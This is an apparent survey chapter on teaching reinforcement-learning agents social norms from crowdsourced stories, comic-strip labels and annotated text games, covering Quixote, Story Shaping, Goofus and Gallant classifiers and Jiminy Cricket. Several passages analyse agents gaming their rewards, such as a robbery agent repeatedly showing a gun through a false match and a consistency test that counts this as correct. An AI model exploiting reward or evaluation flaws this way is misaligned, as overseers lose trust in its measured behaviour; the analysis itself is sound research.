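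3. It adds a smaller score for how close together the sentences come in their respective stories.
4. A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of similar sentences. Each group becomes an event, and the program discards every sentence outside a group.

People on a date at the cinema may wait in line for tickets and later for popcorn. The sentences describing the two waits can be identical, but one comes early in the story and the other comes later, so the score for position helps the program treat them as separate events.

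The program has to discard some sentences because writers include scenery and odd incidents. Li counts about 23% of the sentences in the bank robbery stories as noise, and about half of the sentences in the marriage proposal stories. However, the program identifies noise by how often something appears. In the cinema stories, "Sally slaps John" was too rare to reach the plot graph. If only two or three writers had mentioned John giving up his seat to someone on crutches, the program would probably have dropped that too.

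### Learning the order of events

To learn which event comes first, the program looks at every story that mentions both. If there are n such stories and k of them put event A before event B, the estimated probability that A comes first is k/n. This estimate means little when n is small, so Li and colleagues also calculate a confidence,

c = 1 − s / (n + s),

where s is a number of imagined extra stories whose order is unknown. A rule about order enters the graph only if both its probability and its confidence exceed set thresholds.

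Suppose s is 2, and the thresholds are 0.8 for probability and 0.6 for confidence. If 20 pharmacy stories mention both paying and leaving, and 19 of them put paying first, the probability is 0.95 and the confidence about 0.91, so the rule enters the graph. If only two stories mention both thanking the pharmacist and leaving, and both put the thanks first, the probability is 1 but the confidence is 0.5, so the graph omits the rule and allows the customer to leave before thanking the pharmacist.

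If two events are usually further apart in the stories than in the graph, the program next looks for a rule it had left out that would move them further apart in the graph. Over 128 combinations of settings, this reduced the average error in these distances by 42% for a fast-food restaurant and 47% for the cinema date. In Li's thesis, the program also learns which events can't occur in the same story, such as a robber escaping and the police catching him inside the bank.

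None of these rules records why one event comes before another. Customers order before they eat because they have no food until they order. They pay before they leave because of a norm, and they may read the menu before they join the queue out of habit. Li and colleagues note that their graphs mix necessary causes with mere sequence. This does little harm when the aim is to generate stories. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, the 2013 paper whose method Quixote uses, reports that Scheherazade's stories on a new topic were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained writers. But an agent learning norms would need to know which sequences people will insist on.

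### Robbery World

Harrison and colleagues tested Quixote with crowdsourced stories in Robbery World, the simulated bank with a robber called John, a teller called Sally and the police. They used 60 stories from Li's collection, whose writers had described how they thought a bank robbery would happen. In one, John shows Sally his gun and leaves with the money, and a court later convicts him. Cleaning the 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differ only in the order of some events.

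The characters have 97 possible actions between them. A single policy controls everyone, including the police, and chooses one action at a time. The episode ends when John leaves with the money, when the police arrest him or when he dies.

Harrison and colleagues first trained the agent without stories. In one run, they rewarded it for reaching any ending, and the police came at once and arrested John before he had taken any money. In the other, they rewarded it only if John left with the money, and he walked in, opened the till, took the money and walked out without dealing with anyone. Neither run matches the stories, in which John always deals with Sally or the police.

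To use the stories, Quixote needs to know which actions correspond to which events. It relies on word2vec, a program that represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Quixote adds up the vectors of all the words in a sentence to get a vector for the sentence, and does the same for a short description of each action. The similarity between an event E and an action A is then

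sim(E, A) = (1 / n_E) Σ cos(e, A),

where the sum runs over the n_E sentences in the event's cluster and e is the vector of one sentence. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

An action corresponds to an event if their similarity is above a threshold. Several actions can correspond to one event. If no action does, Quixote deletes the event from every plot. It then builds the trajectory tree. The agent receives a reward of twice the similarity for each action that advances the story and −1 for every other action. Unlike in Pharmacy World, the reward does not depend on how many stories contain the event.

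The threshold has a large effect on how much of the stories remains:

| Threshold | Plots | Nodes in the tree | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John keeps showing Sally the gun |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same robbery as with matches made by hand |
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police |

Higher thresholds produce fewer plots because more events disappear, and plots that differed only in those events become identical. At a threshold of 0.8, the program found no match for any event with the police, so the agent had no reason to involve them.

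At 0.7, the program missed the matches for Sally taking the money from the till and for the police arriving. The agent included both actions anyway, presumably because Sally can't hand over money that is still in the till and the police can't arrest John before they arrive. Reinforcement learning can fill such a gap when a later reward depends on the missing step, but not reliably when only a norm requires it. This is why the agent in Pharmacy World stole when a purchase was missing from its tree.

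### Why the gun kept coming out

At a threshold of 0.6, the program accepted matches that make no sense. Harrison and colleagues give the example of "John sees Sally", an event that none of the actions reasonably matched. The program still matched it with an action that scored above the threshold, and the agent received reward for many different events when John showed Sally the gun.

Adding up word vectors makes this kind of mistake likely. For example, "John sees Sally" and "John shows Sally gun" (with small words left out) share two names. If all word vectors have the same length and different words have zero similarity, the shared names alone give a cosine similarity of 2/√12, or about 0.58. A similarity of just 0.1 between "sees" and "shows" raises it above 0.6. A sum also ignores word order, so "John gives Sally money" and "Sally gives John money" have the same vector, although one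 describes a deposit and the other could describe a robbery.

False matches can also earn more reward than correct ones. For example, a correct match with a similarity of 0.8 that requires one step of preparation yields 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, while a false match with a similarity of 0.6 that requires no preparation yields 1.2. John can show the gun repeatedly without moving, so an agent that maximises this reward will do so whenever it advances the story.

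Harrison and colleagues call a policy consistent with the stories if the events it completes form one of the plots used in training. The policy at 0.6 passes this test. The test checks which events in the tree the agent has completed, and any action matched to an event completes it. Once the program has matched seeing Sally with showing her a gun, the agent can "see" her in this way and still follow an acceptable plot. The test relies on the same wrong match that caused this odd behaviour, so it counts the behaviour as correct.

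The test also becomes easier as the threshold rises. An agent trained at 0.8 has to follow one of three short plots, and the program has removed the police from all of them. All four policies trained on stories, including the one with hand-made matches, were consistent, but they did not all have to meet the same standard.

Harrison and colleagues expect that most people would find the behaviour at 0.6 unnatural, but they report no test with human judges. Such a test would be a better check, because people who know how a robbery usually goes can judge the behaviour without relying on the program's matches. It might also be needed to set the threshold. The program misses events when the threshold is high and detects events that did not happen when it is low, and the rewards alone do not show that 0.7 works well in this particular bank.

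### Typical and acceptable behaviour

Even with perfect matching, the agent would have robbed a bank. The agent trained without stories took money from the till without threatening anyone. At a threshold of 0.6, the stories led the agent trained with them to show Sally a gun repeatedly, which is more typical of a robbery but much worse for her.

Some of the stories end with John's arrest and conviction, which readers understand as punishment for the robbery. In Quixote, however, an arrest earns a reward like any other event that advances the plot. The same policy controls John and the police, so the agent does not pursue John's interests separately, and the reward gives it no reason to avoid the robbery.

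According to Li's thesis, stories from crowd workers make it possible to learn social and cultural norms as well as procedures. This is plausible in situations where people usually behave well. For example, most people who describe buying medicine will describe paying for it. But the program processes stories about a pharmacy and stories about a bank robbery in the same way, so the pharmacy agent is more honest because someone asked for stories about buying medicine.

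Choosing a respectable subject for the stories does not fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues measure how typical an event is by the share of stories that contain it. About 10% of the stories about a cinema date include a kiss. This figure helps estimate how surprising a story with a kiss would be and, combined with the order of events, when a kiss usually happens. But whether a kiss is acceptable depends on whether the other person wants it, which can't be determined from how often kisses appear in the stories.

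The instructions could affect what writers describe. Writers asked how a considerate person would behave in a pharmacy would give opinions about good conduct, while those asked how a visit usually goes would describe routines. The bank robbery writers were asked what they thought would happen.

### Rewarding the agent for making a story's facts true

In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) replaced the large collection of stories with a single one. They tested their method in text games, where the player reads descriptions of a place and types short commands. The method compares facts in the story with facts in the game instead of matching events to actions.

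Both sets of facts take the form of a knowledge graph, which is a collection of triples consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. The sentence "I drink coffee in the kitchen", for example, yields

(You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen).

A language-processing model extracts these triples from the story before training. It replaces each verb with a standard label, which removes some differences in wording. Keeping the verb as a relation also records that the act took place. This matters for acts whose effects are hard to express as facts, such as drinking coffee, after which the character no longer has it.

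A second graph describes the game. After each step, a question-answering model trained on text games reads the latest description and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?". The program turns the answers into triples and adds them to the graph.

The agent's total reward for a step is

r′ = r + α(n × ρ) + βr_e.

Here r is the task reward from the game, n is the number of triples the agent has just added to its graph that also appear in the story graph, and ρ is the reward for each of those triples. The term r_e encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for finding facts it has never had in its graph before. The designer sets the weights α and β.

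If the story mentions drinking coffee, the agent earns ρ, before weighting by α, the first time it drinks coffee. A second cup earns nothing because the triple is already in the graph. Facts about places could be rewarded more than once, since an agent that leaves the kitchen and comes back might add the same triple again unless the program keeps a record of it.

Story Shaping is meant to change which policy is best, and it can because, despite its name, it isn't potential-based shaping. In *9:05*, one of the games, a man wakes up late and has to go to work. He can leave immediately and win, or he can shower and eat first, which earns no points in the game. Agents without a story won in about 7 steps on average, and agents with one took about 16. A win is worth 5 points and the discount factor is 0.9, so at the start of the game a win on step 7 is worth about 2.66 and a win on step 16 about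 1.03. Leaving exploration aside, the rewards from the story have to be worth at least the difference, 1.63, to make showering and eating first worthwhile.

### What the text games tested

Peng and colleagues wrote a story of one or two sentences for each of three games about everyday activities. The story for *9:05* mentions a Pop-Tart and a shower. In Shopping, the agent has to buy clothes, and the story mentions getting a coupon and trying the clothes on. In See Doctor, the agent has to get medicine, and the story mentions drinking hot water, taking a shower, seeing a doctor and getting a prescription.

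Each trained agent ran 20 times and received a "commonsense score" of 2 points for each act it performed from a short list. People also compared transcripts of agents trained with and without a story, with at least ten people judging each pair.

| | 9:05 | Shopping | See Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps without a story | 7.25 | 6.30 | 14.30 |
| Average steps with a story | 16.30 | 12.35 | 19.15 |
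| Commonsense score without a story | 0.40 of 4 | 0.90 of 4 | 0.70 of 8 |
| Commonsense score with a story | 3.90 of 4 | 3.70 of 4 | 6.70 of 8 |
| People who saw more common sense in the agent with a story | 64% | 67% | 54% |
| People who saw more in the agent without one | 9% | 8% | 23% |

With or without the story, the agents won every run of *9:05* and Shopping and 95% of runs of See Doctor.

The commonsense score is weak evidence of common sense because the listed acts are the ones the story mentions, so a high score shows that the agent did what it was rewarded for. The human judgements are more independent, and the preference was statistically significant in *9:05* and Shopping but not in See Doctor. People did not find the agents with stories clearly easier to understand. In *9:05*, 45% found the agent without a story easier to understand and 36% the agent with one, and some said a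 shorter path was easier to follow.

Peng and colleagues describe the results as evidence about both common sense and social norms, and their question to participants combined the two. But the agents differ mostly in matters of habit, health or thrift. Skipping breakfast or paying full price for a shirt wrongs nobody. In their example from Shopping, the agent without a story also pays the staff before taking the clothes. These games therefore do not test whether a story can stop an agent from harming someone to finish sooner.

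Another game, set in a fantasy town, used less innocent stories. The agent had to reach a meadow, and could do so as an adventurer, a thief, a "bum" or a thug, depending on its story. In their stories, the thief takes gold bars from a manor and a sack of gold from a religious hall, and the thug hits and kills a watchmaker who cheated him.

Twenty-nine new participants read about a character and tried to pick the matching agent from two transcripts. They chose correctly 58% of the time for the thief, 63% for the adventurer, 65% for the bum and 73% for the thug. They chose wrongly between 12% and 24% of the time, and otherwise couldn't tell. The method therefore conveyed violence at least as recognisably as any other behaviour. Every agent also reached the meadow. Peng and colleagues include hitting the watchmaker in a score for what they call "role-aligned norms". That is reasonable for a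 game that needs a convincing villain, but it means they use "norm" for any behaviour that fits a character.

### Stories from a chatbot

Peng and colleagues also had ChatGPT write stories in January 2023. They gave it a description of the opening scene and the goal, but it had never seen the game. Its stories included things that aren't in the games, such as a directory of shops in the mall. The agents still completed every game. In *9:05*, 71% of participants saw more common sense and knowledge of social norms in the agent with ChatGPT's story, while 14% saw more in the agent without one. In Shopping, the figures were 63% and 25%.

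Using a chatbot makes stories almost free, but it also hands over some of the choice about what to imitate. ChatGPT would not write a story for the thug because of the violence. It did write one for the thief, recommending the gold bars in the manor and advising him to avoid places where stealing might have consequences. Anyone using this method to teach norms would still have to check the stories. (The published results include a thug in this comparison too, although Peng and colleagues write that they left the role out, so it is unclear which story that agent used.)

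### What each method needs from its text

Quixote and Story Shaping put different demands on writers and lose different parts of what they write:

| | Quixote in Robbery World | Story Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 60 about one situation, in simple sentences | One, in ordinary prose |
| What counts as a match | An action whose description is similar enough to the event | A new fact in the game that is identical to one in the story |
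| Order of events | The agent has to follow a path in the tree | Any order earns the reward |
| Something the game lacks | The program deletes the event from every plot if it finds no match | The fact never earns a reward, and the agent can still earn the others |
| A step the writer leaves out | Another writer may supply it, or the agent may find it by trial and error | The agent may find it by trial and error |

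Because Story Shaping requires identical triples, it should make fewer absurd matches, such as matching the story event of seeing Sally to the action of showing her a gun, but it should also miss more real ones. If the story mentions "medicine" and the term in the game is "antibiotics", the triples differ and the agent gets no reward for obtaining the antibiotics, unless the extraction programs produce the same word for both.

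A single story takes little effort to collect, but it leaves the agent dependent on one writer. If the writer forgets to mention paying for the medicine, no other story fills the gap, and in a game that allows theft the agent could make "you have the medicine" true by stealing it.

Story Shaping is flexible because it ignores the order of events. The agent can shower before or after breakfast, regardless of the order in the story, and Peng and colleagues rely on trial and error to teach it any order that the game enforces. Norms about order are different because the game may let the agent break them. Suppose that in a story a customer waits in line, pays and goes home with the medicine. The robot could push to the front, pay, stand at the back of the line for one step on its way out, and still collect the reward for waiting.

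## A children's comic strip as a source of norm labels

Quixote and Story Shaping learn from stories in which no behaviour is marked as wrong, so they would reward a crime if the story contained one. *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine Highlights, shows two boys in similar everyday situations. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so readers can tell good behaviour from bad by which boy is acting. The strip has taught children manners this way since the 1940s.

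In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Spencer Frazier, Md Sultan Al Nahian, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison used the strip to train a program that classifies descriptions of behaviour as acceptable or not. They later called such a classifier a normative prior, because it is trained before the agent has a particular task. The same classifier can then guide a robot in a pharmacy and a clerk in a post office, without anyone having to demonstrate good behaviour in either place.

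### Labels that come with the text

The name of the boy in each sentence supplies its label, so nobody has to judge the sentences one by one. The data consists of 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) say they chose recent strips to keep the norms up to date. They also replaced the boys' names with pronouns, because a classifier could otherwise score perfectly by looking for the word "Goofus".

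Half of the strip shows bad conduct, which demonstrations rarely contain. Scobee and Sastry had to infer what was forbidden from what demonstrators never did, but the strip shows Goofus doing forbidden things. A lesson also needs to appear only once to be labelled, whereas Scheherazade would discard an event that only two or three writers mentioned.

However, the labels don't show how good or bad a behaviour is. Leaving a mess and stealing are both labelled bad, so the classifier can't learn from the labels that stealing is worse. The dataset is also small, because the magazine publishes only one strip a month.

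### What the classifier learned

The most accurate classifier in the 2019 study used BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The researchers trained it further on half of the sentences and tested it on the other half. The classifier matched the strip's own label for 90.8% of the test sentences, compared with 81.8% for a group of 20 people.

The comparison shows that the sentences contain enough information for a program to recover the strip's labels without the names. It does not show that the program understands norms better than people do, because the program had just been trained on nearly 700 sentences from the same strip, and the strip's labels counted as the correct answers. The researchers also asked the people a different question, whether the behaviour was surprising. Some parents would be surprised by a boy who finishes his chores before playing, even though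 he is behaving well. The human figures may also contain an error. The study reports a correlation of 0.277 between the people's answers and the labels, but with equal numbers of good and bad sentences, an accuracy of 81.8% implies a correlation of at least 0.64.

The 2025 study repeated the test with a different split of the data, training on 832 sentences and testing on 555. BERT scored 94.05%, while a program that detects whether a text sounds positive or negative scored only 62.46%, so BERT must have learned more than whether a sentence sounds positive.

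In the same study, Al Nahian and colleagues also trained BERT on a smaller set of 819 sentences that had usable pictures, and the best accuracy from text alone was 72.90%. That training set was only about a fifth smaller, which seems too little to explain a drop of 21 percentage points, and they do not explain the drop. The later strips may be harder to classify, but whatever the reason, an accuracy above 90% is not a safe estimate of how well the classifier does on new sentences, even from the same strip.

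The 2019 study also tested the classifier on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story plots, and on a set of science-fiction texts. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracies of 83% and 85% on them without further training. These figures are uncertain because they do not match the tables in the original study, which gives results both with and without further training. The researchers had also filtered both sets before the test. Many sentences in an ordinary story describe actions that are neither good nor bad, such as walking into a room. An agent in a game spends much of its time on such actions, and accuracy on selected sentences is a poor guide to how the classifier will score them.

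### Naming the norm

Labelling behaviour "bad" does not show which norm someone broke, and an agent or its designer may need to know. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues tried to add this information in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022). They had online workers state in their own words which social principle a picture upheld or violated, then sorted the answers into 13 groups, such as politeness, patience and cleanliness.

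A model trained on these labels chose the intended principle first for 32% of test examples. People who read the same kind of description chose it first 14% of the time. But they saw just one example of each principle, and nobody ranked the intended principle first for three of the 13, including cleanliness. The labels seem at least partly responsible, because many actions fit several principles, and the model had learned from other labels which one this group of workers and researchers tended to pick.

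For the 2025 dataset, three workers labelled each picture from a fixed list of 27 values, and their agreement was again only moderate. The language model GPT-4o then chose two values for each picture. When people reviewed 100 of these answers, they accepted at least one of the two values 93% of the time and both 61% of the time. This is an easier test than agreeing on labels, because a reviewer can find a suggestion reasonable without having thought of it.

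### Multiplying two policies

The classifier's output can be part of an agent's reward, like the norm rewards in earlier experiments, or it can change the agent's choices directly. Griffith and colleagues introduced the second method, called policy shaping, in 2013 as a way to use people's advice about which action is best. The agent learns a policy from the task reward, and a second source of advice then raises or lowers the probability of each action.

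Suppose the pharmacy robot's task policy is to steal with probability 0.7 and buy with probability 0.3. The norm advice gives stealing a score of 0.1 and buying a score of 0.9. The robot multiplies the two numbers for each action:

- Steal: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- Buy: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

These add up to 0.34. Dividing each by 0.34 gives new probabilities of about 0.21 for stealing and 0.79 for buying.

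The advice has multiplied the odds of buying by 9, from 3:7 to 27:7. If the advice gave both actions the same score, the probabilities would not change. This is useful when the classifier favors neither action, because the robot then continues with its task.

A robot that steals on a fifth of its visits is still not acceptable. The advice also has less effect as the task policy becomes more certain. If training on the task reward has made the robot steal 99% of the time, the same advice lowers this only to about 92%. The advice would have to favour buying by more than 99 to 1 for the robot to buy more often than it steals. A designer can avoid this by making the robot always take the action with the best advice, but then the task policy has no influence.

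Policy shaping gives advice that makes an offence less likely from the first step of training, whereas an agent that learns from a norm reward usually has to commit the offence before it is penalised. Policy shaping also adds no extra reward that the agent could collect repeatedly in a loop. Because the advice can act on a finished policy, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) could apply it to trained game-playing agents without retraining them.

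Advice about the present action does not make an agent plan ahead. Wu and Lin's robot could plan a route past several crying babies because it learned from a norm reward. Advice applied to a finished policy would favour comforting a baby only once the robot was next to one.

### Three ways to use the classifier

In the 2021 study (journal version 2024), the agent receives both a task reward and the classifier's classification of each action. The classifier produces two scores, L_norm for "acceptable" and L_non for "unacceptable". These scores are logits, which can be any positive or negative number and are converted into probabilities. For example, if L_norm is 2.2 higher than L_non, the probability of "acceptable" is 0.9.

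All the agents use the same learning method, advantage actor-critic. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The actor then shifts towards actions that turn out better than the critic expected. The baseline agent learns from the task reward R alone, and the other three use the classifier as follows:

- GG-pos (GG stands for Goofus and Gallant) replaces the reward with R × L_norm.
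- GG-mix replaces it with R × (L_norm − L_non).
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and multiplies the actor's own logit for each action by (L_norm − L_non).

GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the task reward by the verdict instead of adding the two, so an action that earns no task reward earns nothing for being kind either. With GG-mix, an action that the classifier rates as equally likely to be good or bad also earns zero, however useful it is. If a world gives a reward of −1 for every step, as Pharmacy World does, a rude step with a verdict of −3 earns −1 × −3 = 3, so the agent gains by being rude. Al Nahian and colleagues describe no negative task rewards in their worlds, so this problem probably did not arise there.

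GG-shaped multiplies logits, whereas the pharmacy example multiplies probabilities. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so a rule equivalent to the one in the pharmacy example would add the advice to the actor's logits.

The difference can reverse the result. Only the gaps between logits affect the actor's probabilities, so a task policy of 0.7 for stealing and 0.3 for buying can have logits of −0.36 and −1.20, or logits of 1.64 and 0.80, which are each 2 higher. Advice of 0.1 for stealing and 0.9 for buying corresponds to verdicts of −2.2 and 2.2.

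| Actor's logits (steal, buy) | Logits after multiplying by the verdict | Probability of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| −0.36, −1.20 | 0.78, −2.65 | 97% |
| 1.64, 0.80 | −3.61, 1.75 | 0.5% |

The same policy and the same advice therefore lead to almost certain theft in one case and almost none in the other. This happens because a positive verdict makes a negative logit more negative. An actor that trains with this rule can adapt its logits to it, but its only reward is still the task reward, so it may not learn to follow the classifier's advice.

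### A playground, a bank robbery and a post office

Al Nahian and colleagues built three small text worlds, each with a different conflict between the task and good behaviour.

In Playground World, the agent is a member of a sports team and has to put on its gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. Along the way it can help its teammates, interrupt them or make fun of them, but none of this is necessary. Superhero World is more like the pharmacy. The agent must get information about a bank robbery and then stop it. It can beat an informant and shoot the robbers, or it can take the longer route of doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender.

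In Clerk World, the agent earns reward for finding and stamping forms in a post office. It can also help customers and a colleague, but each time it does, one randomly chosen form becomes worthless. No action in this world is clearly wrong, so the test is whether the agent will give up some of its own reward to help others.

The agent picks from a list of short commands such as "aid" or "go west". The classifier judges sentences, so the researchers had 50 online workers describe how someone in the agent's role would carry out each command, and kept three descriptions per command. At every step, the program picks one of the three at random. Each agent trained for 1,000 to 4,000 episodes, depending on the world, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

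| World | Task reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | All agents reached the maximum | GG-pos and GG-shaped took optional "normative" actions about 40% of the time, and the baseline learned to leave them out |
| Superhero | All agents reached the maximum | GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route, GG-shaped took it more often than not, and the baseline preferred the violent one |
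| Clerk | The baseline scored highest, and GG-shaped earned about 40% of the best observed score | Only GG-shaped helped others to any great extent |

The Superhero result is the most relevant to theft. A classifier trained on a children's comic made two of the agents give up a shorter, violent route, and they still completed the task. The comic never covers the setting in which they were tested.

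In Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest this was because the norm reward did not make up for the lost forms. Their formulas point to a simpler explanation. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by the verdict gives zero. But GG-pos did take optional actions in the playground, where helping a teammate also appears to earn no task reward. The formula does not explain this, and the program may have differed from it.

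Throughout training in Clerk World, GG-shaped was between two and six times as "normative" as the others, but it lost more than half of the task reward. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much normative behaviour matters relative to the task. A designer can reduce the effect by scaling down the classifier's output, but must then choose a weight by hand, as Kou and colleagues did for their robot's discomfort penalty.

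Nobody outside the research team rated how the agents behaved. Online workers wrote the descriptions, but the researchers decided which actions counted as normative, defining them as any available actions that are off the shortest route to the goal and don't make the agent fail. Taken literally, this would include making fun of a teammate, because the agent can do it and still finish, so the 40% in Playground World may include some rude actions. The Superhero World result is clearer because the researchers compared normative with non-normative actions there.

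### Whose manners?

*Goofus and Gallant* expresses the norms that one American publisher wants children to learn. Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier learned the norms of Western culture, which are not universal, and that a norm from an older strip may no longer hold. Their stated aim is alignment with the norms of a particular group of people, not with morality in general. They add that their method works with any classifier, so a different society could train one on its own stories.

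That reply is fair about the method itself. In practice, a society would need a large collection of stories with reliable labels, and the researchers admit that such collections are uncommon. Being able to swap the classifier also makes it easy to choose bad norms. Al Nahian and colleagues note that reversing the sign of the classifier's output would produce an agent that prefers to break the rules.

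The strip's audience matters as much as its country. When the researchers asked workers to name principles in 2022, the examples they provided included listening to your parents, doing your chores and not talking to strangers. These are good rules for an eight-year-old, but a post office clerk has to talk to strangers.

Larger norm models, such as Delphi, draw on far more judgements, many of them from internet forums. The 2025 study argues that such data carries the biases of those forums, while experts wrote the strip to teach good behaviour. Using the strip replaces the forums' biases with an editor's, which are harder to measure because the strip gives only one verdict on each act. With several annotators, researchers can at least check who agrees with whom. For example, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements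 of 11 language models with those of 100 people, grouped by gender, age and income.

The 2022 study could have measured disagreement with the strip, because its workers judged whether the behaviour was acceptable without knowing which boy was in the picture. Instead, the researchers removed the annotations where the workers' judgement did not match the strip's, about one in seven, which reduced the set from 900 to 772. Some of these pictures may have been hard to read, but others may have shown behaviour that the workers accept and the publisher does not. Removing them makes the training data cleaner, but it also hides the cases in which people's norms differ.

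### One sentence at a time

The classifier receives a description of only one action, but the same action can be acceptable in one situation and wrong in another. "He walked out with the medicine" could describe a customer who has paid or a thief. Quixote's tree can distinguish these cases as long as it includes the purchase, but the classifier has no record of the agent's earlier actions.

Some sentences are hard to classify even with their full context. In one example from the strip, a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera, and apologises. Breaking the camera was bad and admitting it was good, but the sentence can have only one label. Al Nahian and colleagues report that their classifier has difficulty with such cases.

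On the 819 sentences with pictures, a model that used both the picture and the text reached 76.77%, compared with 72.90% for the text alone. The test set was small, so this is a difference of about six sentences. When the task was to name the principle, however, adding a written description of the scene made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the descriptions were so long that they obscured the important details.

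They suggested in 2022 that a classifier may need information about what the characters are thinking, what they did before and what happened afterwards. An agent could supply some of this from the record of its own past actions. But the strip's sentences are short and mostly describe a single moment, so a classifier trained on them would get little training in using such a record.

### Actions that sound polite

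The classifier judges descriptions, so it can reward an agent for actions that merely sound polite. The 2021 study gives the classifier's average scores for 36 commands, which show how far a command's score can be from what most people would expect:

| Command | Average score for "acceptable" | Average score for "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 |
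| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Only five of the 36 commands score higher for "unacceptable" than for "acceptable": beating the informant and walking north, south, east and west. Walking south scores worst of all the commands in the three worlds. Shooting the robbers scores slightly better than prompting them to surrender. However, the classifier scores asking the informant above beating him, and calling the police well above shooting, which may be how the agents in Superhero World still learned to take the peaceful route.

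Some of these scores may be due to the workers' wording. Al Nahian and colleagues found that workers sometimes used charged words for plain actions such as going, waiting or looking, but not for actions where one would expect them, such as shooting robbers.

To measure the effect of wording, the researchers trained GG-mix in Superhero World on each of the three sets of descriptions separately, keeping the world, its rewards and the available actions the same. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the actions that the researchers had labelled as normative. With the remaining set, the classifier mislabelled some actions, and the agent mixed good and bad ones.

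The researchers reply that they had outsiders write the descriptions so that their own expectations would not influence the results. This stops them from writing a flattering sentence for every act they want the agent to choose. They also say the results are a reminder that norms are subjective and that people can describe good behaviour in ways that make it sound bad. But shooting a robber is the same act in every description, so the classifier is making a mistake when its verdict changes with the wording, even if norms are subjective.

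Averaging the classifier's verdicts over many descriptions of the same action would reduce errors caused by one worker's wording, but not errors that most descriptions share, such as classifying making fun of others as acceptable. The agent does not control the wording in these worlds because the program picks a description at random. An agent that described its own actions could steal an item instead of paying for it and raise its score by rewording the description of the theft.

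## Social norms and game score in text adventure games

A player's commands in a text adventure, such as "open window" or "take lamp", are already words, so a classifier can judge them without anyone first writing descriptions of the actions. The games are also much larger than worlds built for experiments. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) count 1,838 locations in the 25 commercial games they use in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, compared with 12 in the three worlds that Al Nahian and colleagues built.

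Task reward and social norms also conflict in these games, because players often earn points for harmful actions. In one game, the player earns points for killing a lizard gruesomely. In others, the player gets no points for helping an old man and loses none for blowing pepper in a butler's face. Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs, which take a direct route to the full score, and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

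### Labels in the source code

The 25 games come from Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s. Students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of code, marking every line where something morally significant happens. Because they labelled the code instead of recorded games, the labels cover every act that a game allows, including those that no tester thought of trying.

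Jiminy Cricket is a set of text adventure environments in which each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act counts as bad if any aspect of it is bad, even if the circumstances might justify it.

The basic agent, CALM, has two parts. A small language model trained on records of people playing other games proposes commands, and Q-learning chooses between them. Hendrycks and colleagues added a classifier trained on ETHICS, a collection of short everyday scenarios with moral verdicts. If the classifier's score for a command a exceeds a threshold, the agent lowers its estimate of that command's value:

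Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10.

This is a form of policy shaping, and a deduction of 10 is large enough to act as a ban. However, the classifier's only input is the command, turned into a sentence such as "I take lamp," so it has no information about who owns the lamp.

The table shows averages over all 25 games. Agents started each game from five different positions. Immorality is the total severity of the harm an agent did to others in one episode, and completion is the share of the remaining points it earned.

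| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice between proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the true labels instead of the classifier | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its table.) But these agents earned less than 4% of the available points. The experts' routes contain few unnecessary offences and still have a total immorality score of 14.12, so an agent good enough to finish the games would probably have to choose between points and good behaviour much more often.

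Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a norm reward of −0.5 for each immoral act. It worked less well than policy shaping, with an immorality of 2.15 when the classifier identified the acts and 1.26 with the true labels. The comparison is uneven because policy shaping deducted 20 times as much. As with the pharmacy robot, a penalty has to exceed the reward for the offence, and 0.5 may often be too little. The researchers note that one advantage of a norm reward is that it can depend on what happened after the action.

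### Proposing fewer harmful commands

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) intervene earlier, in the model that proposes commands. Their agent, GALAD, gets its knowledge of norms from Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Delphi has 11 billion parameters, which makes it too slow to run at every step of training, so they use it once, before the agent plays, to train a proposer about a hundredth of its size.

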